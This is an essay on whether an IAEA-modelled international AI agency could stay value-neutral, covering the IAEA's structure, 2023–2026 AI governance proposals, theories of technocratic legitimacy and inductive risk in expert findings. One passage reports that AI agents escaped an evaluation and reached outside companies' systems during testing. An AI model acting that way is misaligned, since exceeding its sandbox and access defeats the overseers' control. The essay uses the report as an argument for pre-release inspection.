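# Whether narrow technical agencies modeled on the IAEA can stay value-neutral on AI

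## What does the IAEA do, and what would a copy of it for AI do?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna that promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Since 2023, company executives, heads of government, academics and the UN Secretary-General have pointed to it as a model for a body to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Part of its appeal is the belief that inspectors measure how much uranium a state holds and how far the state has enriched it, while governments argue about the rest. On this view, an AI agency would test what a system can do, report the result and stay value-neutral, taking no side between contested values. The IAEA does separate measurement from political argument, but less cleanly than people who make the comparison usually assume.

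### The Statute and the treaty behind it

Seventy states signed the agency's founding treaty, the Statute, on 26 October 1956, after a conference of more than a month with eighty-two participants. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, thought it remarkable that every participant supported the text, given how much atomic energy mattered to international security. The agency came into being the next year, once enough states had ratified the Statute.

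The IAEA has a duty to promote nuclear technology as well as police it. Its Statute lists seven functions. The first four are encouraging research on peaceful uses of atomic energy, supplying materials, exchanging information and training scientists. The fifth is safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and analysis the agency uses to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The sixth is safety standards.

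The IAEA's Statute alone would require few states to admit inspectors. Under it, the agency applies safeguards to what it supplies or supervises, and to anything else only at the request of the states concerned. A separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude an agreement with the IAEA that puts all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities under safeguards. The five parties with recognized nuclear-weapon status (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have no such duty. An AI agency with a similar statute but no equivalent of the NPT could inspect only states that volunteered. Anyone designing such a treaty for AI would also have to consider that the NPT exempted the states with the most to inspect.

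### Secretariat, Board, Conference, Council

The Secretariat consists of a Director General and the professional staff, who inspect and report. The agency's technical reputation depends mostly on them. To protect it, the Statute forbids them to seek or accept instructions from anyone outside the agency, and every member state promises not to try to influence them. Their independence is limited, however, because the Board of Governors appoints the Director General for a four-year term, with the General Conference's approval, and has authority and control over the Director General's work.

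The Board has 35 member states, each with one vote, and it carries out the agency's functions. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in atomic technology, plus the most advanced member in any of eight world regions that the ten leave out. The General Conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a fixed number for each region. Technical standing therefore gives a state political weight. A faithful copy for AI would reserve seats for the states furthest ahead in AI, starting with the United States and China. The nuclear formula has itself been contested. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces seven decades of negotiation over who sits on the Board.

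All members sit in the General Conference, which meets once a year. It approves the budget, admits new members and can suspend old ones. On most questions of substance it can only make recommendations. Only the UN Security Council, which is outside the agency, can impose binding sanctions or authorize force. The agency must notify the Council when its work raises questions of international peace and security.

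Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, the Board rather than the inspectors decides whether a state has failed to comply. In the text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board then calls on the state to remedy whatever non-compliance "it finds to have occurred" and reports the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

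Iran's case shows how long an inspection result can take to reach the Security Council. Inspectors found traces of uranium at sites that Iran had not declared, and Iran failed to explain them. On 12 June 2025 the Board formally found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Sending that finding to the Security Council took another resolution, which the Board passed fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026. Twenty-three states voted for it, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to the Reuters report in The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The referral carries no sanctions of its own, and Russia and China could veto any that followed, as bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) pointed out.

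Even inspection depends on politics for access. In a July 2026 interview with the Russian state news agency РИА Новости (*Рафаэль Гросси*, 2026), Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had not been able to return to the Iranian sites that the United States had bombed. He said that the agency should formally have had access already, but that as a realist he understood access had become tied to the talks between Washington and Tehran.

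### What people have proposed for AI

The proposals use the terms "frontier model" and "capability evaluation". A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the term covers a different set of models each year. A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Testers often switch off the system's built-in refusals and filters to learn what it could do for someone who had got around them.

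In May 2023, OpenAI's post *Governance of superintelligence* proposed an agency for AI modeled on the IAEA. According to a TRT World summary in June 2023, the agency could restrict deployment, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. The power to restrict deployment goes beyond the IAEA's powers, since the IAEA cannot stop a state from switching on its own power reactor. The post also said the agency should concentrate on existential risk and leave issues such as what an AI may say to individual countries. This narrower job is meant to keep contested values out of the agency, but choosing it means deciding which risks deserve an international agency, and people who worry more about other risks would not call that decision neutral.

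In June 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he would favor an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, also backed the idea. Member states created something milder. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) lists the steps: Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023, all 193 members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the General Assembly set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue is for building agreement, but neither has inspectors.

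*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an organization that would certify whether each country's oversight of AI met international standards, leaving national regulators to oversee the companies. Member states would enforce the standards by refusing imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and they could also deny those countries specialized hardware. The design follows international arrangements for civil aviation, shipping and combating money laundering. Such an agency would assess regulators and might never run a capability evaluation itself.

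*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI, and a US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for AI* (Belfield, 2025) stays closer to the nuclear model. It proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonize and monitor national rules for frontier AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement under which a state without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The chip agreement would give states a reason to accept the agency's monitoring, as the NPT does for the IAEA. But because access to chips would depend on the agency's certification, a state that lost access would have a strong reason to dispute the agency's neutrality.

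A series of political proposals followed in September 2026. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which has its own inspectors.

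The prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched the most specific of the governmental plans. As A News described it, companies would develop open and verifiable security protocols, test models before deploying them and submit to independent audits. Governments would agree on common standards and build joint channels for reporting serious incidents. UN members would work toward an institution that could set standards, facilitate verification and bring states together when AI systems reach certain capability thresholds. A threshold is the level at which a measured capability triggers a duty or restriction. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA. More than 20 other countries have joined the proposal, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*.

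Of these plans, the Norwegian-Finnish one is closest to the IAEA's division of labor. When a technical result crosses a threshold, governments meet to decide what to do. The choice of threshold matters a lot, because whoever sets it decides what governments have to meet about.

At the opening of the General Assembly's debate that month, Guterres compared AI with the management of nuclear weapons in the Cold War. He asked the leading AI states to share information about emerging risks and cooperate on testing, and called for a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight, as ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate* reported. On 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, he urged countries to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*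 (2026). The Brussels Times reported that he said the oversight must be independent and credible. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for independent oversight, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He also said he would press the matter on his successor, who takes office in the new year.

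In 2023 Guterres talked of an agency, but by Bridgetown he was talking of a framework, which could mean a single inspectorate or something much looser. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* gives the looser reading some support. It describes a layered arrangement taking shape before the General Assembly's next events, an informal plenary on 15 December 2026 and the Global Dialogue in May 2027. The UN would coordinate, standards bodies would write technical requirements, national governments would make and enforce the law, and independent evaluators would verify compliance. Under that plan, the IAEA's tasks would be spread over institutions that answer to different authorities, and no single agency would copy it.

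### The Director General's doubt

Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, doubts that anyone can copy it for AI. РИА Новости's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), published on 7 July, reports that he is no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thinks the world of algorithms is so complex that it is almost impossible to cover what happens in Russia, China and the United States, and he asked how anyone could put all of that into one bag and pretend to be governing it. The report's headline, which means "Grossi came out against global control over artificial intelligence", is a little stronger than his words.

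He did not want to leave AI ungoverned, and favored a practical approach based on common criteria. He thought it very important to work with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA does with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race* quotes him as saying at a UN town hall on 23 July that "the diffuse way in which models are developed" makes an IAEA for AI difficult, and that the world needs a collaborative platform for defining rules of behavior.

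His position deserves attention because he knows what inspection takes. But he was also a candidate to succeed Guterres, and any of the five permanent members of the Security Council, including the three countries he named, can block a candidate. He may have worded his remarks partly to avoid offending them.

Grossi and Guterres seem to contradict each other. Grossi calls AI development diffuse, while Guterres told the General Assembly in September that the power it brings is "highly-concentrated". They may be describing different stages. Training a frontier model takes very large amounts of computing power, which only a few companies can obtain, so an agency that inspected at that stage would have few sites to visit. Once a company releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can copy them and the company can't recall them. Grossi's objection is strong against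 an agency that tries to track models after release, but much weaker against one that tests them before release.

An agency also has reason to inspect AI systems before release because incidents can occur during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic reported that its own systems had reached third parties' systems during tests. These incidents happened before the systems reached customers, as Biometric Update observes, so an agency that waited until release would have missed them.

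Grossi's alternative also keeps more of the IAEA than his tone suggests, because somebody still has to choose the common criteria and decide what counts as a minimum guarantee. He does give up inspection across borders. AbdulRasheed Hussain, a Nigerian policy analyst, described the likely result to Legit.ng, saying that the most powerful actors may ignore the rules without binding standards and some means of holding people to account.

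### Two meanings of value-neutral

People can mean two different things when they call the IAEA neutral, and conflating them causes much confusion about an AI agency.

One form of neutrality is impartiality, which means applying the same rule in the same way to every state or company. Grossi claimed it in his July interview with RIA Novosti, when asked about nuclear fuel that a British-backed company planned to supply to Ukraine. He answered that inspectors would check every gram of the fuel once it arrived, that his job was to rule out diversion at every nuclear plant in the world, and that this applied to Iran too. He said that a party to the NPT has to accept inspections and should not politicize them by claiming that the agency has singled it out because of which country it is. Iran disputes that the agency is impartial. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, complained that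 the September resolution demanded compliance without acknowledging the American and Israeli attacks, which Tehran considers the main reason inspectors cannot reach the sites.

The other meaning is freedom from value judgement, which requires reaching a finding without deciding what matters or which error is worse. The IAEA comes closest to this when it measures nuclear material. Before the strikes of June 2025, it estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% purity, according to bne IntelliNews. Two inspectors with opposite opinions of Iran, Israel and nuclear power could examine the same containers and write down the same number. But measurement alone could not settle how much material is enough to worry about. The agency uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it says that a bomb cannot be excluded. Setting that amount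 requires a judgement about how bad it would be to miss a bomb.

An agency can be impartial even when its standards contain value judgements. If the IAEA applies one significant quantity to Japan and Iran alike, it is impartial, but the quantity still reflects a judgement about risk. An agency can also be biased when its measurements are value-free. If inspectors took samples only in countries that their largest funders distrusted, the program would be biased even if every laboratory result were accurate and free of anyone's opinion.

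For AI, impartiality looks easier to secure than value-neutrality. An agency could run the same capability evaluations on every company's frontier model and publish all the scores on the same day, but someone would first have to choose what to test for. In the IPS Journal essay, a former chief of staff at the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, objected that the Security Council's September meeting on AI left out its social, economic and labor consequences, which she thinks can be just as serious as losing control of AI agents. An agency that tested every company's models for cyberattack capabilities and never looked at jobs would treat the companies alike but still take a side on which harms deserve attention.

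## Why would expertise give an agency the right to decide?

The unelected staff of an AI agency would have to decide what to test for and which results should worry governments. Supporters of such bodies usually defend them on grounds of technocratic legitimacy, meaning rightful authority based on expertise and results rather than election or representation. That defense needs an argument, because knowing more than other people does not by itself entitle anyone to give them orders. If an engineer finds that a bridge would collapse in a strong wind, the town has good reason to believe her, but it still has to decide whether to close the bridge, strengthen it or accept the risk.

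### Cooperation on tasks

The classic argument for technical agencies comes from the Romanian-born political theorist David Mitrany, in *A Working Peace System* (1943). Mitrany wanted governments to start by cooperating on specific tasks, without first agreeing on a constitution for a federation or a stronger league, as many peace plans of the time required. States that disagreed about ideology could still run railways, shipping and aviation jointly, because they all needed these services. Each task would have its own agency, with whatever members and powers the task required. A railway agency might cover one continent, while an aviation agency would have to cover the world. As people came to rely on the agencies, their governments would have more to lose from a war.

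Scholars call this approach functionalism, but its founder, Mitrany (1948), wrote in *The Functional Approach to World Organization*, "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety." He complained that reformers would sooner fight over a theory than cooperate on a problem.

Mitrany's answer to who decides inside an agency was "technical self-determination", meaning that the nature of the task would determine the policy and officials would only have to work out what the task required. He therefore made no provision for democracy in his agencies, as Theiler (2022) explains in *International functionalism and democracy*, and several critics have called this antidemocratic and naive. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French rereading of Mitrany, similarly argues that he trusted so much in common needs that he ended up suggesting experts could resolve political conflicts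 by debate. Theiler partly defends him, arguing that technical self-determination is an inessential addition to functionalism. If Theiler is right, states could keep Mitrany's single-purpose agencies and still decide their policies democratically.

Some tasks determine policy far more than others. Air traffic control comes close to what Mitrany had in mind, since everyone wants aircraft to stay apart and physics determines much of the rest. The task "prevent severe harm from AI" determines much less. An agency cannot infer from it whether to delay a model that would speed up drug research but could also be used to design a pathogen.

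The functionalist Ernst Haas, quoted in *Why International Organizations Hate Politics* (Louis and Maertens, 2021), thought that an activity becomes uncontroversial through a political process that starts from conflict. If he is right, governments may eventually treat AI testing as routine, but only after they have argued about what it is for.

### Results in place of votes

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf put the case for experts in more general terms. *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) explains that he identified two grounds on which the European Union could justify its authority. These were input, meaning democratic participation by the people, and output, meaning solving problems for the people. A technical inspectorate offers citizens almost no participation, so its claim to authority has to rest on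 output.

That works well when people can recognize success. Anyone can tell whether an international postal service delivers letters. An AI agency that did its job perfectly could point only to an absence of disasters, and a sceptic could reply that there had never been much danger. Its supporters would have trouble proving otherwise, because they could not observe what would have happened without the agency.

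Giandomenico Majone, who wrote about European regulation, argued that elected politicians may delegate a decision to an independent agency when the aim is efficiency, that is, when a better policy can leave people better off overall. Expertise helps to find that policy, and an agency that does not face elections can keep long-term commitments that politicians would be tempted to break. But expertise cannot show who ought to lose when a decision takes from one group to give to another, and Majone thought that only a democratic majority could justify such a decision.

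Majone's test is hard to apply to AI because many safety rules both reduce risk for everyone and favor some companies or countries over others. If an agency required every frontier model to pass an expensive evaluation before release, everyone might be safer, but the cost would hurt a small developer more than a large one. A ban on training anything more capable than today's best model would have far larger distributive effects, since it would lock in the lead of whichever companies and countries were ahead when it began. By Majone's test, experts could estimate how much danger the ban would avert, but they would have no special standing to impose it.

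### A standard for bodies that nobody elects

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) sets out the fullest standard for judging such institutions. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. The paper's standard is for normative legitimacy. If an institution has the right to rule, those subject to its rules have some moral reason to comply, or at least not to interfere, even when they think a rule is mistaken.

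A government that restricts a model because an agency's evidence convinced it has taken advice. The agency needs authority if it expects the government to act even when unconvinced, and expertise alone does not give the government a reason to comply.

Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that consent by states is enough, because many states are undemocratic and abuse the people they claim to represent. They also think it unrealistic to demand of global institutions the democracy that people now expect of states. Their own standard begins with the continuing consent of democratic states and adds three substantive criteria:

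- Minimal moral acceptability: the institution must not persist in serious injustice, above all in violating the least controversial human rights, such as those to physical security and subsistence.
- Comparative benefit: it must provide benefits that people could not otherwise get, and its claim weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better.
- Institutional integrity: what it does must broadly match its own procedures and goals. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that in the 1990s the International Monetary Fund (IMF) relaxed enforcement for borrowers with rich and powerful patrons.

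An institution's claim to legitimacy grows as it meets more of these criteria more fully. Because outsiders often lack the information to judge this, the standard also requires what Buchanan and Keohane call epistemic virtues. The institution must produce reliable information and deliver it, in a form they can use, to those who hold it to account. It must also let other people, such as researchers and campaign groups, use the information to challenge its goals and dispute whom it answers to. Such challenges matter at institutions like the World Bank, which Buchanan and Keohane say has long been highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

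A secretive institution has been compared to a seller who will not let a mechanic examine a used car. The buyer may reasonably assume the car is bad. Something similar happens in nuclear safety, where the IAEA has no legal power to impose its standards. Hibbs (2017), in *Why Does the IAEA Do What It Does?*, notes that a state which refuses to host one of the agency's expert reviews may lead its own population to conclude it has something to hide. The agency's expertise gives it real but limited influence there. The Board has never agreed to make the safety standards binding, and after the Fukushima accident powerful states defeated a proposal that would have committed them to host reviews. The IAEA's power to inspect nuclear material comes instead from treaties that governments signed, and its expertise is a reason to trust it with that power.

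An agency that tested AI models could probably meet this standard's moral minimum without much trouble. To show comparative benefit, it would have to improve on the testing that companies and national institutes do, either by finding dangers they miss or by being more credible when it reports dangers. To show integrity, it would have to run the same tests on American and Chinese models, even when one of those governments paid much of its budget.

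Openness would be harder, because details of how a model performed on a biological weapons test might help someone build such a weapon, and companies would want to protect trade secrets. Buchanan and Keohane allow some secrecy, since their presumption in favor of transparency is strong but rebuttable. Still, the agency would often have good reasons to withhold the evidence that outsiders needed to check its work.

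Their rule about consent also fits AI poorly. It counts only democratic states, so China's agreement would not add to the agency's legitimacy, but without that agreement the agency could not inspect models in one of the two leading countries.

### How organizations appear technical

One assumption so far has been that an agency's work really is technical. Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore questioned that in *Rules for the World*, their 2004 book on international bureaucracies. They argued that these bodies gain authority by appearing to serve others impersonally and to exercise no power of their own. That authority comes partly from the states that delegate tasks to them, partly from the moral causes they stand for and partly from their expertise. Expert authority in particular depends on appearing apolitical, as they put it in a line that Louis and Maertens quote: "The greater the appearance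 of depoliticization, the greater the authority associated with the expertise."

An organization therefore has a motive to describe its choices as technical even when they are not. Barnett and Finnemore's example is the IMF, which prescribed remedies meant to remake troubled economies on the market-based model known as the Washington Consensus. They also noticed a strain on staff, because an organization whose authority depends on neutrality has to claim a neutral position even in the many situations where none exists.

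Louis and Maertens study how organizations keep up the appearance of being apolitical from day to day. They treat it as something that staff and delegates perform by presenting themselves as experts, reducing problems to numbers, writing in standard neutral formats and letting decisions drag on until the pressure for them has gone. Sometimes this is deliberate, but often it is only professional habit.

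Maertens saw this in 2011, when she spent three months at the UN Environment Programme, which sends experts to assess environmental damage after wars. A coordinator there described the assessments as neutral and science-based, and a director later told her that the organization was more accepted because it was less political. Yet its 2003 report on Afghanistan called for strong environmental authorities, and its 2007 report on Sudan urged better legislation and more capacity at every level of government. The advice may have been sound, but no one can determine from soil samples how strong a ministry ought to be. A government that wanted a smaller state could have accepted every measurement and still rejected the recommendations.

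In *International Organization as Technocratic Utopia* (2021), Jens Steffek traces the idea that scientists, lawyers and administrators should manage international relations back to the nineteenth century, and finds that it dominated the building of institutions from the 1940s to the 1960s. The IAEA dates from those years, and its founders were following a political program of their time, which promised to replace dangerous power politics with competent administration. That makes it hard to present the technical agency as a form of organization outside politics.

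But none of this shows that technical agencies get their facts wrong or that the program was a bad one. Barnett and Finnemore, Steffek, and Louis and Maertens explain how expert bodies come to have authority, not whether they deserve it. Defenders of these bodies have a reasonable case that they do.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders can start by pointing out that without an agency, governments would rely on their own intelligence services and on what companies chose to tell them, and most of the world's population has no more say over those than over an agency. Nobody is about to set up a world parliament to supervise AI instead. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, argues that international institutions can have some legitimacy on instrumental grounds (for the good they do), even if they are neither democratic nor the product of free and fair agreement.

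A narrow technical mandate may also protect an agency from the effects of public opposition. According to Louis and Maertens, Liesbet Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Gary Marks found that such opposition does less harm to international organizations that are more specific and scientific. This supports Mitrany's instinct to give each agency one job. It is also a reason not to make an AI agency responsible for employment, copyright and disinformation as well as catastrophic risk.

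Even a show of neutrality is useful, because officials whose authority depends on looking impartial have a lot to lose if someone catches them taking sides. Buchanan and Keohane describe how this can work when many outside groups watch an institution. Each group knows only a little, but officials cannot predict when someone will combine what the groups know, so they have a reason to behave well all the time. This works only if the outside groups can get information about what the institution does.

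These replies make a persuasive case for having an expert agency and taking its findings seriously, but a weaker one for letting it decide what to do about those findings. An agency can provide most of the benefits that Lefkowitz's argument relies on by reporting accurately to governments and leaving the decision to them.

### What raises public confidence

Researchers can test whether people trust an international body more when experts run it, which is a question about legitimacy in the sociological sense. Dellmuth and colleagues ran an online survey experiment from September to November 2016 with about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of six groups of about 820, each of which read one favorable sentence about an organization. All participants then rated their confidence in the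 organization from 0 to 10. The experiment covered the UN's work on military conflicts, the UN's work on climate change and the IMF's work on financial crises.

All six sentences raised confidence by a statistically significant amount. The table gives the average effect across the three areas. The sentences are slightly shortened IMF versions from *Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023).

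| Quality tested | What participants read about the IMF | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic performance | Its actions strengthen democracy in affected countries | 0.528 |
| Technocratic procedure | It responds on time to financial crises | 0.460 |
| Democratic procedure | It holds its meetings about financial crises in public | 0.425 |
| Fair performance | Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.383 |
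| Technocratic performance | Its actions are effective | 0.368 |
| Fair procedure | All countries have an equal say in its decisions | 0.256 |

The experiment did not test expertise or impartiality, the two qualities that a supposedly value-neutral agency would be most likely to advertise. The technocratic procedure came second of the six, but the sentence describing it to participants was about speed. They did not read that scientists had made the decisions or that the organization had used the best available evidence. For the fair procedure, they read about countries having an equal say, not about an organization applying the same rule to everyone.

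The results also differ by subject. For the IMF, every sentence except the one about an equal say had a significant effect. For climate change, none did. For military conflicts, the area closest to the IAEA's work, only the two democratic sentences did. The experiment could easily have missed real effects because each subject had fewer answers than the combined figures, so it doesn't show that people are indifferent to a security body's competence. But it also doesn't support the idea that competence can replace openness.

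Dellmuth and Tallberg added four regional organizations, including the European Union and the African Union, to the same experiment. The combined effects then ranged from 0.241 to 0.419. None of the effects was significant for any regional body taken separately, where each sample came from a single country. One explanation they consider for the differences is that people demand more of an organization with more authority. If so, an AI agency that could block the release of a model would need more than a reputation for good science.

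Who controls the agency may matter too. Dellmuth and colleagues cite research by Tana Johnson, who found that organizations lose perceived legitimacy when they give major states such as the United States and Russia a special say. Copying the reserved seats on the IAEA's Board could therefore make an AI agency seem less legitimate.

### Four conditions for leaving a decision to experts

The arguments for technocratic legitimacy are at their strongest when four conditions hold.

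An agency's members must agree on its goal. Mitrany's agencies could ignore ideology because communists and capitalists both wanted the trains to run. The parties to the NPT agreed, at least on paper, that no more states should acquire nuclear weapons. Governments have no comparable agreement about AI, and some consider falling behind a rival the greater danger.

Technical agencies also need an agreed measure of progress toward their goal. Without one, an agency cannot show that it is producing results, and each member can judge it by a different test. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium in kilograms, but there is no comparable unit for how dangerous an AI system is. Even with a good measure, the agency would still face inductive risk, the risk of drawing a wrong conclusion. How much that risk matters depends on how bad each possible error would be.

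Outsiders must be able to check the agency's results. Otherwise they have to trust that it is competent and honest, and they would struggle to tell a technical agency from one that only looks technical. A second laboratory can analyze the same uranium sample, but repeating an AI evaluation requires access to the same model with the same safeguards switched off, which usually only the company that built it can grant.

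Finally, the costs must not fall mainly on one side, because otherwise the agency is redistributing and Majone's argument for delegation no longer applies. The nuclear system meets this condition only partly, since the NPT exempts the recognized nuclear-weapon states from compulsory inspection. Hibbs describes how members have softened the imbalance by agreeing to raise funding for technical assistance along with funding for safeguards. For AI, a limit on training would burden the United States and China most, while a limit on chip exports would burden the countries that cannot make their own chips. An agency's economists could estimate the costs of both limits, but they could not determine from their expertise who should bear them.

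## Can a technical finding be free of value judgements?

Even with an agreed goal and a good unit of measurement, an AI agency would have to draw conclusions from evidence that falls short of proof. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can do that without making value judgements. Defenders of the value-free ideal think scientists should try. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, describes it as the principle that moral, political and other non-epistemic values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. The ideal permits epistemic values, such as reliability, which concern knowledge itself. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, discusses a softer version, under which scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic judgements as much as possible when they make genuinely scientific choices.

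Betz supports the value-free ideal on democratic grounds. Governments base decisions on scientific findings, so if experts' moral views shaped those findings, a few experts would help set goals that elected institutions should set. The problem would be worse for an international agency, because its members share no electorate that could correct the experts.

### How much evidence is enough?

The classic argument against the ideal comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. It runs as follows:

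1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be.
5. The seriousness of a mistake is an ethical matter, so scientists make value judgements in doing their job.

The second step is hard to dispute. The philosopher Heather Douglas explains in *Science Wars and Policy Wars* (2009) that testing a hypothesis always leaves a gap between the evidence and the theory, even in sciences that predict very well. Rudner illustrated the fourth step with a factory. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but would need less confidence to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how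 sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had insisted on being that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously asked themselves the question.

An agency looking for danger can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) calls the chance of such errors inductive risk, a term it traces to the philosopher Carl Hempel. With any given test, the agency can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. A better test can reduce both, but it costs money. Douglas puts the price of a two-year cancer study on 200 rats at roughly $3 million.

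### A rule for declaring danger

A little algebra shows how much a verdict can depend on the harm that errors would cause. Suppose an agency must decide whether to declare an AI model dangerous, and the evidence puts the probability that it is dangerous at p. A false alarm causes harm C_F, a missed danger causes harm C_M, and a correct verdict causes none.

If the agency declares danger, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it does not, the expected cost is p × C_M. It should declare danger when the first cost is lower:

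(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives C_F < p × (C_F + C_M), and therefore:

**p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)**

This is a simple case of the Bayes criterion, under which a rational person takes the action with the highest expected value. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey 1956) used the criterion to analyze Rudner's argument. Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so nobody has to put a figure on how bad a catastrophe would be, but somebody has to say how many times worse it would be than a false alarm.

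Suppose two states receive the same evidence about a model and agree that it has a 20% chance of being dangerous. State A thinks a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so it acts whenever the chance is above 5%, as it is here. State B thinks the two errors are equally bad, so it acts only when the chance is above 50% and does not act in this case.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
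| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of a missed danger | 19 | 1 |
| Expected cost of declaring danger | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Expected cost of not declaring it | 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Verdict | Dangerous | Not dangerous |

Two states can reach opposite verdicts without either misreading the evidence if one would act on a 5% risk and the other only on a 50% risk. More research might settle the matter by showing that the risk is below 5%, where neither would act, or above 50%, where both would. If the risk is between those levels, an agency that announces a verdict sides with one of the states.

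The rule also works in reverse, from an agency's threshold to the value judgement it implies. An agency that declares danger at a 20% probability is acting as if a miss were at least four times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody on its staff has thought about the ratio.

State A's 5% concerns the probability that a danger exists. The 5% that scientists use as a level of statistical significance instead limits how often a test will raise a false alarm when there is nothing to find. But choosing a significance level also means balancing false alarms against missed detections, and the IAEA has to strike a similar balance in its inspections. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's admission that there was "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

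### Reporting the probability and leaving the verdict to others

Jeffrey drew the opposite lesson from Rudner's argument. He argued that if accepting a hypothesis means weighing how serious an error would be, and that depends on what people do with the hypothesis, then scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might want to use it on a child and a vet on a pet monkey. The same evidence could justify giving it to the monkey but not to the child, so a scientist who pronounced the vaccine safe or unsafe would serve one of them badly. If the scientist instead tells both how probable it is that the vaccine is safe, each can make the right decision.

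This is good advice for an international agency. If the agency reported 20%, both State A and State B could use the figure, while a verdict of "dangerous" would impose A's values on B.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, and has had to decide that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view. He admitted other difficulties too. There was no satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, and physics books present Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability.

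Rudner is right that a judgement remains, but it often makes no difference to what states decide. If the evidence supports any probability from 10% to 30%, State A will act and State B won't, whichever figure in that range is correct. If the evidence supports anything from 3% to 30%, State A's decision depends on where in the range the probability falls, and an agency that reports only "about 20%" has made that decision for it. Publishing the whole range would avoid this.

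Douglas's more damaging objection is that scientists run inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. Her example is a 1978 study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. They gave rats one of three doses for two years and examined slides of their livers for tumors. Regulators relied heavily on the results for female rats. Pathologists have evaluated those slides at least three times, once at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency and once at the request of the paper industry, and counted a different number of tumors each time. In the industry's 1990 review, seven pathologists could not readily agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules as a result.

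Pathologists will miss some cancers if they treat every borderline growth as harmless, and raise false alarms if they treat them all as cancer. It would normally help to hide from the pathologists which animals received dioxin, and Douglas favors doing so where it works. But the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, so the pathologists could recognize those slides anyway.

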